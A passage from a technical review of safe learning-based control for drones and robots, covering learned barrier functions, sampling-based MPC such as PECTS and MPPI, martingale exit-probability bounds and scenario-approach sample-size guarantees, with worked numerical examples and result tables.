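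PETS was not designed for safety. It maximises an average reward, in which 19 good particles can outweigh one that crashes. Its first trial also uses random actions, which is too dangerous for a drone in a corridor. Chua and colleagues warn that the predicted variance takes arbitrary values far from the training data, so a small variance in a part of the corridor where the drone has never flown is not evidence that the prediction is accurate.

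### Searching with random action sequences

The solvers in the earlier designs mostly use derivatives to improve a plan. Yin, So and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Beyond the Horizon*, point out that such solvers can get stuck or fail to converge on highly nonlinear problems, and that derivatives may not be available. A sampling-based optimiser doesn't need derivatives. It draws action sequences at random, simulates and scores each one, and uses the scores to decide where to sample next.

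Random shooting keeps the best action sequence it draws. *PA-MPPI* (2025), a paper on quadrotor navigation, describes this as largely inefficient. PETS uses the cross-entropy method, which draws each new batch from a distribution fitted to the best sequences of the previous batch. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages all the sequences, with weights that grow exponentially with reward.

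That average can be unsafe even if every sequence in it is safe. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor, and the drone must pass at least 30 centimetres from its centre. One plan passes 40 centimetres to the left and has a reward of 10. Another passes 40 centimetres to the right and has a reward of 9. With a reward scale of 1, MPPI gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the averaged plan passes about 18 centimetres to the left and hits the pillar. Yin and colleagues can rule this out only if the set of safe action sequences is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two safe sequences is also safe. They acknowledge that obstacles usually break this assumption.

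Constraints also make many samples unusable. If each random action has a 50% chance of keeping a trajectory safe, only one 15-step sequence in 32,768 is safe throughout, and a batch of 200 will almost certainly contain none. Reiter and colleagues note that rejecting unsafe samples raises the number needed in highly constrained systems.

Yin and colleagues repair the batch at every predicted step. Whenever a trajectory becomes unsafe, it restarts from the current state of a randomly chosen safe trajectory and continues with its own remaining actions, so the next step begins with a full batch of safe trajectories. In simulated races with a one-fifth-scale car, this "rewiring" cut the number of trajectories needed for the same collision rate from 190 to 40.

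### Two ways to learn a barrier

Yin and colleagues also learn the barrier function, though they assume a known model or simulator. They pick an existing controller and train a network to predict the smallest safety margin the vehicle will ever have if that controller takes over now.

A drone 70 centimetres from the centreline has a margin of 30 centimetres to the wall. If it is hovering, a controller that brakes fully will keep that margin. If it is moving toward the wall at 1.2 metres per second and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, it needs 18 centimetres to stop, so its smallest future margin is 12 centimetres. The function that gives the exact smallest future margin is a valid barrier because the vehicle can always follow the existing controller, which keeps that value from falling. A trained network only approximates this function, and Yin and colleagues note that checking whether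 a network meets the definition of a barrier can be intractable.

Even so, the approximation helped prevent crashes. When a simulated quadrotor had to fly fast through a narrow corridor close to the ground, only the planner with the learned barrier avoided crashes at every horizon tested, including one of just ten steps. On the real car, Yin and colleagues deliberately used a cost function that rewarded collisions. The car completed ten laps without a collision when it used the learned barrier, while two planners without the barrier crashed.

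Kaypak and colleagues cannot use this method directly, because their robot starts with neither a model nor a map. Their method, PECTS (probabilistic ensembles with CBF-constrained trajectory sampling), adds a learned barrier to PETS. A simulated laser scanner with 36 beams and a range of 5 metres detects nearby surfaces. Software then samples states around the robot and labels each one unsafe if the robot's body would touch a surface there, and safe otherwise. The robot can therefore learn where a wall is without hitting it, whereas Gros and Zanon's learner has to infer the limits from penalties for violating them.

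A network $h_\phi$ learns from these labels. Training penalises values below a small positive threshold at safe states and values above a negative threshold at unsafe states. Errors on unsafe states count double, and their threshold is stricter, which pushes the learned boundary away from the obstacles. A third penalty applies when an action the robot took would fail the planner's safety check. This favours barriers the robot can satisfy in practice.

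The labels describe collisions, so they contain no information about braking. This doesn't matter for two of the three vehicles in the experiments, which take speed commands and can stop within one step. For the third, which takes acceleration commands, the software enlarges the robot's body in proportion to the square of its approach speed, which is how braking distance grows. The designer has therefore built some knowledge of the dynamics into the sensor, and Kaypak and colleagues list this reliance on complex sensor processing as a limitation.

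### Checking each step of a rollout

PECTS requires the expected barrier value after each step to be at least $\kappa$ times its current value. In the experiments $\kappa$ is 0.95, so the barrier value may shrink by at most 5% per step on average. The expected output of a neural network under random noise has no simple formula, and estimating it by sampling inside every rollout would be slow.

The design of the network provides a shortcut. Its architecture guarantees that $h_\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two states, where $L$ is known as a Lipschitz constant. The average of $h_\phi$ over the possible next states can then differ from its value at the mean next state by at most $L$ times their typical distance from that mean. The planner therefore checks

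$$h_\phi\big(\mu_e(s,a)\big)-L\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_e(s,a)}\;\ge\;\kappa\,h_\phi(s),$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ are the mean and covariance predicted by network $e$. The square root is the overall spread of the prediction.

Suppose $h_\phi$ equals the distance to the wall in metres, so that $L=1$, and the drone is 0.4 metres from the wall. The right-hand side is then 0.38. If an action takes the drone to an average distance of 0.385 metres with a spread of 0.01 metres, the left-hand side is 0.375 and the planner rejects the action. With a spread of 0.004 metres, the left-hand side is 0.381 and the action passes.

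The subtraction covers only the spread that one network predicts, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The planner accounts for disagreement between networks by randomly choosing a network for each particle at each step. It treats an action sequence as unsafe if even one particle fails the check. With enough particles, every network is used by at least one particle at every step.

In each planning cycle, the planner shifts the previous plan forward by one step, draws a batch of smooth random variations around it and simulates them. When a sequence fails at some step, the planner replaces its actions up to that point with the opening actions of a randomly chosen safe sequence, much like rewiring. It keeps the later actions so that the batch stays varied. MPPI weighting then gives an average plan, but the controller never executes it, for the reason the pillar example shows. Instead, the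 planner centres a second batch on this average, checks that batch in the same way and selects the sequence with the highest predicted reward.

If every sequence in a batch fails at the same step, the planner resets the plan to zero and tries again. After five failed attempts, it enters a recovery mode that ignores the task and drops the safety constraint. In this mode, it searches for actions that maximize the left side of the inequality minus the right, weighting the k-th step by 1/k. This is a sensible way to return to safety, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

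### Results in six simulated settings

Kaypak and colleagues tested three vehicles: a unicycle model that can turn on the spot, an Ackermann car that steers with its front wheels, and a double integrator, which takes acceleration commands. Each vehicle had to follow a circular path between two walls and, in a separate task, reach a randomly chosen goal among obstacles. For every method and setting, they trained policies with five random seeds and evaluated each policy on the same 200 episodes.

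One of the four baselines was PETS with a classifier trained on the same safety labels, where the reward drops by 1,000 for each state the classifier marks as unsafe. The other three, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CUP, are model-free and were trained for 5,000 episodes instead of 500. In the table, the first figure is the average reward (for circles) or the success rate (for goals), and the second is the share of episodes without a violation.

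| Setting | PECTS | PETS + classifier | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, circle | 1195 / 100% | 1275 / 100% | 1234 / 97.9% | 528 / 94.7% | 1137 / 76.6% |
| Unicycle, goal | 99.9% / 100% | 90.8% / 100% | 89.8% / 94.5% | 44.2% / 99.7% | 84.1% / 91% |
| Car, circle | 1154 / 100% | 1239 / 89.5% | 1262 / 94% | 266 / 100% | 1267 / 85.3% |
| Car, goal | 98.0% / 100% | 77.4% / 100% | 3.4% / 84.8% | 0.3% / 99.5% | 4.5% / 82.6% |
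| Double integrator, circle | 1107 / 100% | 1149 / 100% | 1270 / 100% | 289 / 99.9% | 1240 / 80% |
| Double integrator, goal | 100% / 100% | 99.5% / 100% | 99.3% / 86.4% | 100% / 98.4% | 98% / 81.4% |

PECTS was the only method without a violation in all six settings, but it earned less reward on the circle tasks than some equally safe methods. With the unicycle, it earned about 6% less than PETS with the classifier, which earned 1275 and also had no violations. With the double integrator, it earned 13% less than PPO-Lagrangian, which was also fully safe. PECTS sacrificed no reward on the goal tasks, and with the car the model-free methods hardly learned the task.

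The model-free methods are designed to limit the expected total safety cost, so they can meet their own requirement even if an occasional episode is unsafe. PETS with the classifier is therefore a fairer comparison. It was fully safe in five of the six settings, which suggests that the learned model and the safety labels account for much of the safety. It lacks all four of the other components (the barrier condition, the allowance for spread, the prefix replacement and the recovery mode), so the results do not show which of them prevented the violations with the car.

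With no violations in 1,000 episodes, the violation rate of those five policies is below about 0.3% per episode, at 95% confidence. The result is much weaker evidence about the next policy someone trains. If 45% of random seeds led to an unsafe policy, five seeds in a row would still all give safe ones about one time in twenty.

The random disturbances were also very mild. The noise moved the unicycle about 0.6 millimetres per step in each direction, while it could travel 3 centimetres in that time under its own power. The noise was also Gaussian, as the networks assume. The experiment is therefore a good test of learning unknown dynamics and obstacles, but a weak test of flying in gusts.

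Kaypak and colleagues also do not report how many violations occurred during training. They say that the planner often found no acceptable plan in early episodes and had to use its recovery mode. At that stage, the recovery mode depends on a barely trained model and barrier. They leave tests on real robots to future work.

### From a one-step average to the risk over many steps

The check limits how fast the barrier value may fall on average in one step. The user wants to know the exit probability, which is the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set at any time within $K$ steps. Martingales connect the one-step limit to this probability. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. If the expected barrier value after each step is at least $\kappa$ times the present value, then dividing the barrier value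 after $k$ steps by $\kappa^k$ gives a quantity that never falls on average. The vehicle leaves the safe set only if random disturbances use up its whole starting margin, and standard inequalities limit the probability of that.

The oldest of these, Ville's inequality, gives an exit probability of at most $1-\kappa^K h(s_0)/B$, where $B$ is the largest value that $h$ can take. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, replace it with Freedman's inequality, which takes account of how large the random changes are. Suppose $h$ never falls by more than $\delta$ below its expected value in one step, and its variance per step is at most $\sigma^2$. Write $m$ for the shrunken margin $\kappa^K h(s_0)$, and $v$ for $K\sigma^2$, the limit on the total variance over $K$ steps. The exit probability is then at most

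$$\left(\frac{v}{v+m\delta}\right)^{(v+m\delta)/\delta^2}e^{m/\delta}.$$

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the only guaranteed limit $\delta$ on a drop in $h$ comes from the range of $h$. The barrier in PECTS always lies between $-1$ and $1$, which gives $\delta=2$. A typical drop is about a thousandth of that, so the bound is very loose. Kaypak and colleagues therefore prove a version that allows any smaller cutoff $\delta$ and adds the probability that some drop exceeds it. For Gaussian noise, this extra term is $K e^{-\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)}$.

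The difference is large. The car's noise gives $\sigma\approx0.0013$. For a present barrier value of 0.1, $\kappa=0.95$ and a cutoff of 0.006, the three formulas give these upper limits on the exit probability:

| Steps | Time | Ville | Freedman, $\delta=2$ | With the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 s | 97% | 92% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.8 s | 99% | 97% | 41% |
| 50 | 1.0 s | 99% | 98% | 75% |

Kaypak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they computed the last two bounds along an episode of the car following the circle. The older bound stayed close to one throughout. The new one was close to zero for 25 steps, but for 40 and 50 steps it rose whenever the car came near a wall.

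The main cause is the factor $\kappa^K$, which comes from assuming that the car uses its full allowance at every step. That would leave only 8% of the margin after 50 steps. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.99 would cut the 50-step limit from 75% to 0.2%, but the car could then use up only 1% of its margin per step instead of 5%, so it would have to approach walls far more slowly. At $\kappa=0.95$, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a whole episode of 1,000 steps, because $\kappa^K$ is about $5\times10^{-23}$. It covers only about the next half-second, so the car's clean record over 20-second episodes is an observation from simulation.

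Even that half-second depends on bounds that Kaypak and colleagues calculated from the true disturbance distribution, which a robot in this setting would not know. It also requires the learned safe set to lie inside the real one. The barrier condition must hold on the real vehicle too, so the check needs enough slack to absorb the model's errors.

### Keeping each sampled model for the whole rollout

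PECTS picks a new network at every step, so steady errors partly cancel. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a set of complete models and keeps each one fixed for a whole simulated episode. A policy is acceptable only if its expected safety cost stays below a tightened limit in every model.

The theory behind this models the unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process. With enough random draws, at least one sampled model is very likely to be close to the real system, and the tightened limit covers the remaining gap. This can take many draws. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being close enough, it would take about 4,600 to be 99% confident that at least one was. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice.

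Their theorem covers every episode of learning, which no result for PECTS does, but it requires the designer to know a bound on the initial model's error and to have at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. Vignola and colleagues argue that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without such knowledge, because even the first action could not be certified as safe. PECTS starts without this knowledge, so the missing count of training violations matters more. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) also learns unknown dynamics while exploring. It sets its safety margin by adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin to the prediction errors observed so far. The approach has been tried only in simulation.

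Vignola and colleagues tested their method on a physical remote-controlled race car that had to drive around an obstacle with 60 control steps a second. They replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover, and first trained the ensemble on recorded drives. Over three seeds, the car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its safety limit throughout online learning. The limit applies to the expected energy lost in collisions over an episode, so it does not require the car to avoid every collision. A version that enforced the limit only on the ensemble's average estimate lost more energy in collisions during training.

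## How much safety a given number of samples guarantees at one step

Guarantees for learned models depend on error bounds that a designer rarely has. If the model is known and only the gusts are random, the scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, bounds the risk that remains after a plan has passed tests on $M$ sampled gust sequences. This bound holds for any distribution of gusts.

### Why passing the samples limits the risk from a new gust

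Suppose the drone is near the right wall and the controller samples 19 possible gusts. It picks an action that leaves just enough room for whichever of them pushes hardest toward the wall. The next real gust can take the drone past the wall only if it pushes harder in that direction than all 19. The real gust comes from the same distribution as the samples, so each of the 20 is equally likely to push hardest. The risk is 1 in 20, or 5%, whatever the distribution looks like.

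The argument extends to plans with several decision variables if the problem is convex. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, call a sample a support constraint if removing it changes the solution. A convex problem with $d$ decision variables has at most $d$ support constraints. For example, with two variables and straight-line constraints, the best point is usually a corner where two lines meet, and removing all the other lines would not move it.

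Now add the next real gust to the $M$ samples as one more. It can break the plan only if including it would have changed the solution, which makes it one of at most $d$ support constraints among $M+1$ gusts. All $M+1$ are equally likely to be in that group, so the average risk is at most

$$\frac{d}{M+1}.$$

Ten times as many samples therefore cut this limit to about a tenth. Rosolia and Borrelli found a similar pattern in *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019), using a simulation that no such theorem covers. They built a safe set from simulated runs, and the share of states that later left it fell from about 3.6% with 100 runs to about 0.3% with 1,000.

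### Average risk and confidence

The real risk is well above the 5% average when all 19 sampled gusts happen to be weak, because the controller then leaves too little room. Let $v$ be the violation probability of the plan that a particular set of samples produces. In the one-variable example, $v$ exceeds 5% whenever none of the 19 samples falls among the strongest 5% of gusts. This happens with probability $0.95^{19}$, or about 38%.

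Campi and Garatti's main theorem limits the probability of such draws for any convex problem:

$$\mathbb{P}[v>\xi]\;\le\;\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{M}{i}\,\xi^{i}(1-\xi)^{M-i}.$$

Here $\xi$ is the accepted risk per step. The right-hand side is the probability of fewer than $d$ successes in $M$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $\xi$. The designer chooses $M$ large enough to bring this probability down to the confidence parameter $\beta$. The bound is exact for problems in which $d$ samples always determine the solution, so any tighter bound must use more information about the problem.

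One of their examples draws 1,650 random points in a plane and finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that contains them all. Three numbers describe the strip: its slope, height and width. According to the theorem, the strip contains at least 99% of the whole distribution with a confidence of about 99.999%. The best earlier bound gave a confidence of at least $-47.4$, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative.

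A simpler condition is also sufficient and easier to use, though it asks for more samples than necessary:

$$M\;\ge\;\frac{2}{\xi}\Big(\ln\frac1\beta+d\Big).$$

For two decision variables, the three formulas give these sample sizes:

| Accepted risk $\xi$ | Average risk at most $\xi$ | 99.9% confidence, binomial bound | 99.9% confidence, simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 89 | 179 |
| 5% | 39 | 181 | 357 |
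| 1% | 199 | 920 | 1,782 |

Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples because $\beta$ appears only in a logarithm. At a risk of 5%, cutting $\beta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the number of samples given by the simple formula from 357 to 633. Lowering the risk takes many more, since halving $\xi$ doubles the number of samples.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantee contains two nested probabilities and that the inner one, the risk $\xi$, can be undesirable in safety-critical uses. Even if the samples are perfectly representative, some disturbances will still cause the plan to violate its constraints.

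### Counting only the directions a constraint can restrict

A ten-step plan with two actions per step has 20 decision variables, so by the formula $d/(M+1)$, keeping the average risk at 5% would require 399 samples. But the wall constraint at the next step depends on only one of these variables, the sideways part of the first action, because the others can't affect whether the drone is inside the corridor a tenth of a second from now.

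Schildbach (2014), in *Scenario-Based Optimization for Multi-Stage Stochastic Decision Problems*, makes this precise with the support rank $\rho$ of a constraint. It is the number of decision variables minus the dimension of the largest subspace of directions that the constraint never restricts under any sample. (The letter has nothing to do with the decay rate of a barrier.) In the corridor $\rho$ is 1, and it can replace $d$ in the bounds on the next step's risk. An average risk of at most $\varepsilon$ then requires

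$$M\;\ge\;\frac{\rho}{\varepsilon}-1,$$

which is 19 samples for 5%. For the first predicted step, $\rho$ is never larger than the number of actions chosen at one time, so a longer horizon does not require more samples for this guarantee.

The same sample size also keeps the expected share of unsafe steps at or below $\varepsilon$ over a run of any length, because the risk at each next step, averaged over the new draw of samples, is at most $\varepsilon$ whatever state the drone has reached. Schildbach also proves that over an infinitely long run the actual share settles at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability one. Both results assume that the disturbances at different steps are independent and that the controller can always find a plan.

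Schildbach's simulated example shows how tight the bound can be. The system has two state variables that must both stay at or above 1, while the cost function pulls them toward zero, so the controller always operates close to both limits. With $\rho=2$ and an allowed violation rate of 10%, the formula gives 19 samples. Over 10,000 steps, 9.87% of states broke a limit. Earlier scenario-based controllers would have used about 400 samples on this problem and had violations in about 0.05% of steps, which is much safer than required and therefore leads to a higher control cost. *Scenario-based MPC*, a code example from the csnlp software library, repeats the simulation for 200 steps and records 17 unsafe states, or 8.5%, which is within the normal random variation around 10%.

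In *Probabilistically safe controllers based on control barrier functions*, four drones swap places. Each drone has two action variables, so there are eight in total. Each of the six pairs of drones adds one linear collision constraint. These six constraints can restrict at most six independent directions, so $\rho=6$. The formula gives $6/0.05-1=119$ scenarios for a 5% limit and $6/0.1-1=59$ for a 10% limit, as the paper reports.

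These figures are for average risk. With 119 scenarios and $\rho=6$, the binomial bound allows a 45% probability that the risk at a given step exceeds 5%, so 119 scenarios do not guarantee a risk of at most 5% at every step.

To test the 10% limit, the paper runs the manoeuvre 100 times for 90 steps each, with 59 scenarios. It raises the decay rate from 0.2 to 0.9 so that the barrier adds little caution. A step with several collisions counts as one unsafe step. The average share of unsafe steps stayed below 10%. The paper suggests discarding some samples to bring the observed share closer to the limit.

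A second test compares the scenario controller with one based on Cosner and colleagues' martingale method. A one-dimensional system starts at 3.1, just inside a limit of about 3.16, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.9. The scenario controller needs 88 samples to guarantee, with 99.99% confidence, that the risk of crossing the limit in one step is at most 10%. In the test, it stayed inside the limit more than 90% of the time. The martingale controller's theoretical upper bound on this risk is 99%, and its actual risk works out to about 44%.

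The difference comes mostly from the controllers' constraints. The martingale controller only has to limit the average loss of margin, so it may aim for a point close to the limit. The scenario controller has to stay safe under all 88 sampled disturbances, so it aims much further inside it. The test therefore shows that the scenario constraint is stricter near a limit, but it is little evidence of which bound would be sharper for the same controller.

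### The guarantee for 32 samples and the observed violations

Airaldi and colleagues prove a sample-size bound for their controller but do not say what it guarantees for the 32 samples in their experiment. The controller plans one step ahead with two action variables, so the average risk of breaking a barrier condition is at most $2/33$, about 6%. With 99.9% confidence, the risk is at most about 25%. In the simulation, only about 0.1% of states were unsafe.

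The 6% figure can also be checked without the general theorem. The noise in this system is a single number that pushes both state variables in the same direction, so the largest of the 32 draws is the hardest test for both upper limits and the smallest is the hardest for both lower limits. A plan that satisfies the limits under these two draws satisfies them under all 32. New noise can make the plan violate a limit only if it is larger than the largest draw or smaller than the smallest, which has probability exactly $2/33$.

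This argument holds for any plan that passes all 32 samples without using slack, however the controller chose it. That is useful because the controller also averages its cost over the same samples. Removing any sample changes the average and may shift the plan slightly, so every sample can strictly be a support constraint. Drawing separate samples for the cost would also avoid this problem.

The gap between 6% and 0.1% exists partly because the bound has to cover the worst state. Both extreme draws matter only when one variable is near its upper limit and the other is near its lower limit. Near a single limit, only one draw matters, and the bound falls to $1/33$, or 3%. Most of the time neither matters, because the cost function drives the state toward the origin, where the limits are 100 standard deviations of noise away.

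Breaking the barrier condition is also much less serious than leaving the safe set. Suppose the first variable is 0.1 below its upper limit and the decay rate is 0.7. The next margin must then be at least 0.03 under every sampled disturbance. The noise in this variable has a standard deviation of 0.03, so if the largest sampled disturbance is two standard deviations, the controller must aim for a margin of 0.09. About one disturbance in 44 then breaks the barrier condition, but only one in 740 takes the variable past its limit.

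The bound must also hold for every distribution, including those with heavier tails than the normal distribution. A normal disturbance that exceeds two standard deviations does so by only 0.37 standard deviations on average, which the remaining margin is usually enough to cover. With heavier tails, new disturbances would exceed the largest sample just as often but by more, so they would push the system out of the safe set more often. The observed 0.1% therefore depends on this system and its noise, and 32 samples may not give the same rate elsewhere.

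To guarantee a run-wide risk of 5% over 12 steps, each step may have a risk of $0.05/12$, about 0.42%. At 99.9% confidence the simple formula, which Airaldi and colleagues use, gives

$$M\ge\frac{2\times12}{0.05}\,(\ln 1000+2)\approx 4{,}300.$$

The binomial bound reduces this to about 2,200 samples, and 479 are enough to bound the average risk. If the controller planned all 12 steps and the guarantee had to cover the whole plan, there would be 24 variables, and the simple formula would give about 14,800 samples. The short horizon therefore reduces the number of samples needed as well as the solver time.

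For this system, the controller could draw all 4,300 samples and give the solver only the largest and the smallest to check, which would keep the computation manageable. The plan would be more cautious, since the largest of 4,300 normal draws is typically about 3.6 standard deviations instead of 2.1. This would add a margin of about 0.05 in a safe range six units wide. The shortcut does not work for disturbances that change the dynamics themselves, such as a varying thrust, because no single draw is then the worst for every action.

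### When the problem is not convex

An obstacle in the middle of the corridor makes the safe region nonconvex, and realistic rotor dynamics usually make the planning problem nonconvex too. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) gives three reasons why researchers long considered the scenario approach unusable in such cases. The support constraints alone may no longer reproduce the solution, their number may have no useful limit, and the solver may not find the best plan.

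Airaldi and colleagues therefore use a different argument for nonconvex problems, which needs a small safety margin $\zeta$ in the barrier condition. Let $D$ be the range of the actions, $n$ the number of action variables in the plan, and $L$ the Lipschitz constant of the constraint with respect to the actions. Their sufficient sample size is

$$M\ge\frac{2}{\xi^2}\left(\ln\frac1\beta+n\ln\left\lceil\frac{2DL}{\zeta}\right\rceil+\ln\left\lceil\frac2\xi\right\rceil\right).$$

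Because of the factor $1/\xi^2$, guaranteeing a small risk requires very many samples. For two action variables with a range of 1, a Lipschitz constant of 3 and a margin of 0.01, the earlier target of 5% over 12 steps at 99.9% confidence requires about 3 million samples, 700 times as many as in the convex case. No controller could check that many trajectories in a tenth of a second. Airaldi and colleagues describe the theorem's applicability as "arguably limited".

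Most of the increase comes from the method of proof and could be avoided. The inequality behind the formula also covers plans that fail some of their samples, whereas this controller accepts only plans that pass all of them. A grid of $300\times300=90{,}000$ actions over the permitted range would put every possible action within $1/600$ of a grid point in each direction, so the constraint's value at the action would differ from its value at that grid point by at most $3/600=0.005$, half the margin.

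If a plan passes every sample with the full margin, its nearest grid point passes every sample with half the margin. A grid point whose risk of missing that half margin exceeds $\xi$ would pass all $M$ samples with probability at most $(1-\xi)^M$. The probability that any of the 90,000 grid points has such a risk and still passes is at most $90{,}000\,(1-\xi)^M$, which falls below 0.1% at about 4,400 samples. If none does, the plan's nearest grid point has a risk of at most $\xi$, and so does the plan, because the other half of the margin covers the distance between them.

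Nonconvexity alone therefore does not require millions of samples in a problem this small. The grid argument still needs a known Lipschitz constant, which can become very large over a long plan. The argument also doesn't make it easier to find a plan that satisfies 4,400 nonconvex constraints.

*A scenario approach for non-convex control design* (2014) gives an older remedy, which solves several convex scenario problems with different costs. Its guarantee covers every point in the convex hull of their solutions, the smallest convex region containing them all, so a designer can search this region for a good design. However, the confidence parameters of the separate problems add up.

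### Discarding samples

The plan depends on the most extreme samples, so it can change erratically from one draw to the next. One way to reduce this is to draw more samples than necessary, remove the $R$ most restrictive ones and plan with the rest. The corresponding bound is

$$\mathbb{P}[v>\xi]\le\binom{R+\rho-1}{R}\sum_{i=0}^{R+\rho-1}\binom Mi\xi^i(1-\xi)^{M-i}.$$

The extra factor accounts for the controller choosing which samples to remove after seeing them. Finding the best set to remove is rarely practical, since choosing 5 out of 100 samples would mean solving about 75 million planning problems. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the single sample whose removal lowers the optimal objective value most, solves 490. Removing the sample whose constraint has the largest multiplier takes even less computation.

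In Schildbach's example, with a limit of 10%, discarding samples had these effects:

| Samples removed | Samples drawn | Unsafe steps | Mean cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 9.87% | 3.78 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 702 | 7.37% | 3.75 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1,295 | 8.06% | 3.72 | 0.42 |
| 500 | 5,723 | 8.74% | 3.68 | 0.37 |

Removing 500 samples reduced the mean cost by less than 3% and its standard deviation by about 30%, but the controller had to draw 300 times as many samples. The gain might justify the extra sampling for a building, which has minutes to compute each action, but hardly for a drone, which has a tenth of a second. The share of unsafe steps also fell below the limit, because the bound is no longer exact once samples are removed.

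### Bounds calculated after solving

Before planning, the theory has to assume that as many samples as possible will matter. After planning, the controller can count how many actually did. Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*, summarise the resulting theory, which also covers nonconvex problems. Let $k$ be the size of the smallest set of samples that leads to the same solution on its own. With confidence $1-\beta$, the risk is then at most $1-t$, where $t$ solves

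$$\frac{\beta}{M}\sum_{m=k}^{M-1}\binom mk t^{m-k}=\binom Mk t^{M-k}.$$

For a plan with 20 variables, 200 samples and 99.9% confidence, the binomial bound guarantees in advance that the risk of breaking any constraint in the plan is at most about 17.5%. The later calculation gives 4.4% if no samples determine the plan, about 7% if two do, and about 21% if the maximum of 20 do. The last figure is somewhat worse than the advance bound. A drone in the middle of the corridor would therefore usually get a much better certificate than one flying along a wall.

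In convex problems, the constraints that the plan just meets usually identify the samples that matter. *Scen-Opt* (2026), a software toolbox, calculates upper and lower limits on the risk from the number of these samples, $k$. In degenerate problems, where the support constraints alone do not reproduce the solution, the lower limit can fail, but the upper limit, which matters for safety, still holds. In nonconvex problems, finding $k$ may require removing samples one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal.

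A designer can't use a certificate calculated afterwards to choose how many samples to draw. *Margin theory for the scenario-based approach to robust optimization in high dimension* (2023) makes this objection and derives bounds that can be calculated in advance and do not explicitly depend on the number of variables. A controller can also check the certificate and, if the risk is too high and there is time, draw more samples and plan again.

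Gallo and colleagues avoid most of the extra work for problems in which the uncertainty only shifts the limits, as in linear MPC with additive gusts. For each limit, one sample is the most restrictive. Together these samples define the whole permitted region, so their number can be used as $k$. This generalises the argument about the largest and smallest of the 32 draws. The argument holds for any plan that meets the constraints, even if the solver finds only a local optimum or the actuators accept only a few fixed settings.

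In a test on scheduling power stations, using real electricity demand from Spain, the bounds were only slightly more conservative than those of the general theory and took far less computation. A drone with linear dynamics and two walls would have at most two such samples per predicted step. The shortcut does not help with nonlinear dynamics in which the effect of a gust depends on the chosen action.

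### What the formulas assume

The sampled scenarios must be independent draws from the distribution that produces the real gusts, though the gusts within one scenario may be correlated. Recorded data often break this condition, because two sequences taken a second apart may contain the same gust. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) uses recorded prediction errors as samples and keeps only those far enough apart in time to count as independent. This can leave few samples. If wind stays correlated for ten seconds, an hour of flight provides about 360 independent sequences, far short of the 4,300 in the earlier calculation.

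The basic theorems also assume that a plan satisfying all the samples always exists. *Distributed Random Convex Programming via Constraints Consensus* (2012) gives a version for cases where such a plan may not exist, with $d+1$ in place of $d$. Campi and Garatti show that the original bound still limits the probability of finding a solution whose risk is too high. Neither result specifies what the drone should do when no such plan exists. Controllers that add slack for these cases may apply plans that fail some of their samples.

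The confidence parameter $\beta$ covers one draw of samples, but the controller makes a new draw at every step. With $\beta=0.1\%$, a five-minute flight of 3,000 steps may include three steps, on average, at which the risk is higher than $\xi$. By Boole's inequality, a $\beta$ of one in 3 million keeps the probability of any such step during the flight below 0.1%. For two variables and $\xi=5\%$, the simple formula then gives 677 samples per step instead of 357. The smaller $\beta$ makes unlucky draws much less likely, but the accepted risk of 5% remains at each of the 3,000 steps.

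## Safety over a whole run, and whether to sample online at all

A sampled controller can also limit the risk over a complete plan instead of a single step. Suppose each of the drone's ten-step plans has at most a 5% chance of leaving the corridor. That limit doesn't give the risk over the whole flight, because the drone carries out only the first step of each plan before the controller replaces it.

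### A certified plan that the drone never finishes

A 5% limit on the risk of each plan is compatible with almost any risk over the whole flight, depending on which steps of the plan carry the risk. The following examples assume that every plan uses its full 5% and that gusts at different steps are independent. If all the risk is in the first step, the drone has a 95% chance of leaving the corridor within six seconds. If the risk is spread evenly, at about 0.5% per step, the chance is 14% after three seconds and 95% after a minute. If all the risk is in the tenth step, for example because every plan ends close to a wall, the drone never leaves the corridor, since the controller always replaces the plan before that step.

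Unlike a fixed plan, replanning also lets the drone correct for gusts that have already struck, so the real risk may be lower than the plans suggest. Cordiano and colleagues conclude that the actual violation probability of sampled MPC over a run is hard to assess. For this reason, *Robust Model Predictive Control via Scenario Optimization* (2012) analyses repeated replanning separately from the single plan. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also warns that a constraint on one stage does not automatically give a joint guarantee over all stages or over repeated operation.

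### Carrying a guarantee through replanning

For linear systems, a guarantee can still hold after replanning if the random part of the motion does not depend on the plan. In the safety filter of Wabersich and colleagues, for example, the deviation from the nominal trajectory has the same distribution however often the controller changes that trajectory. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) uses this independence to prove that the constraints hold at every time step of the real run. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (2025) proves a similar result for a controller that also optimises its feedback online. The controller keeps the previous policy as a fallback, so replanning never has to raise the probability of a violation. However, both results apply to each time step separately.

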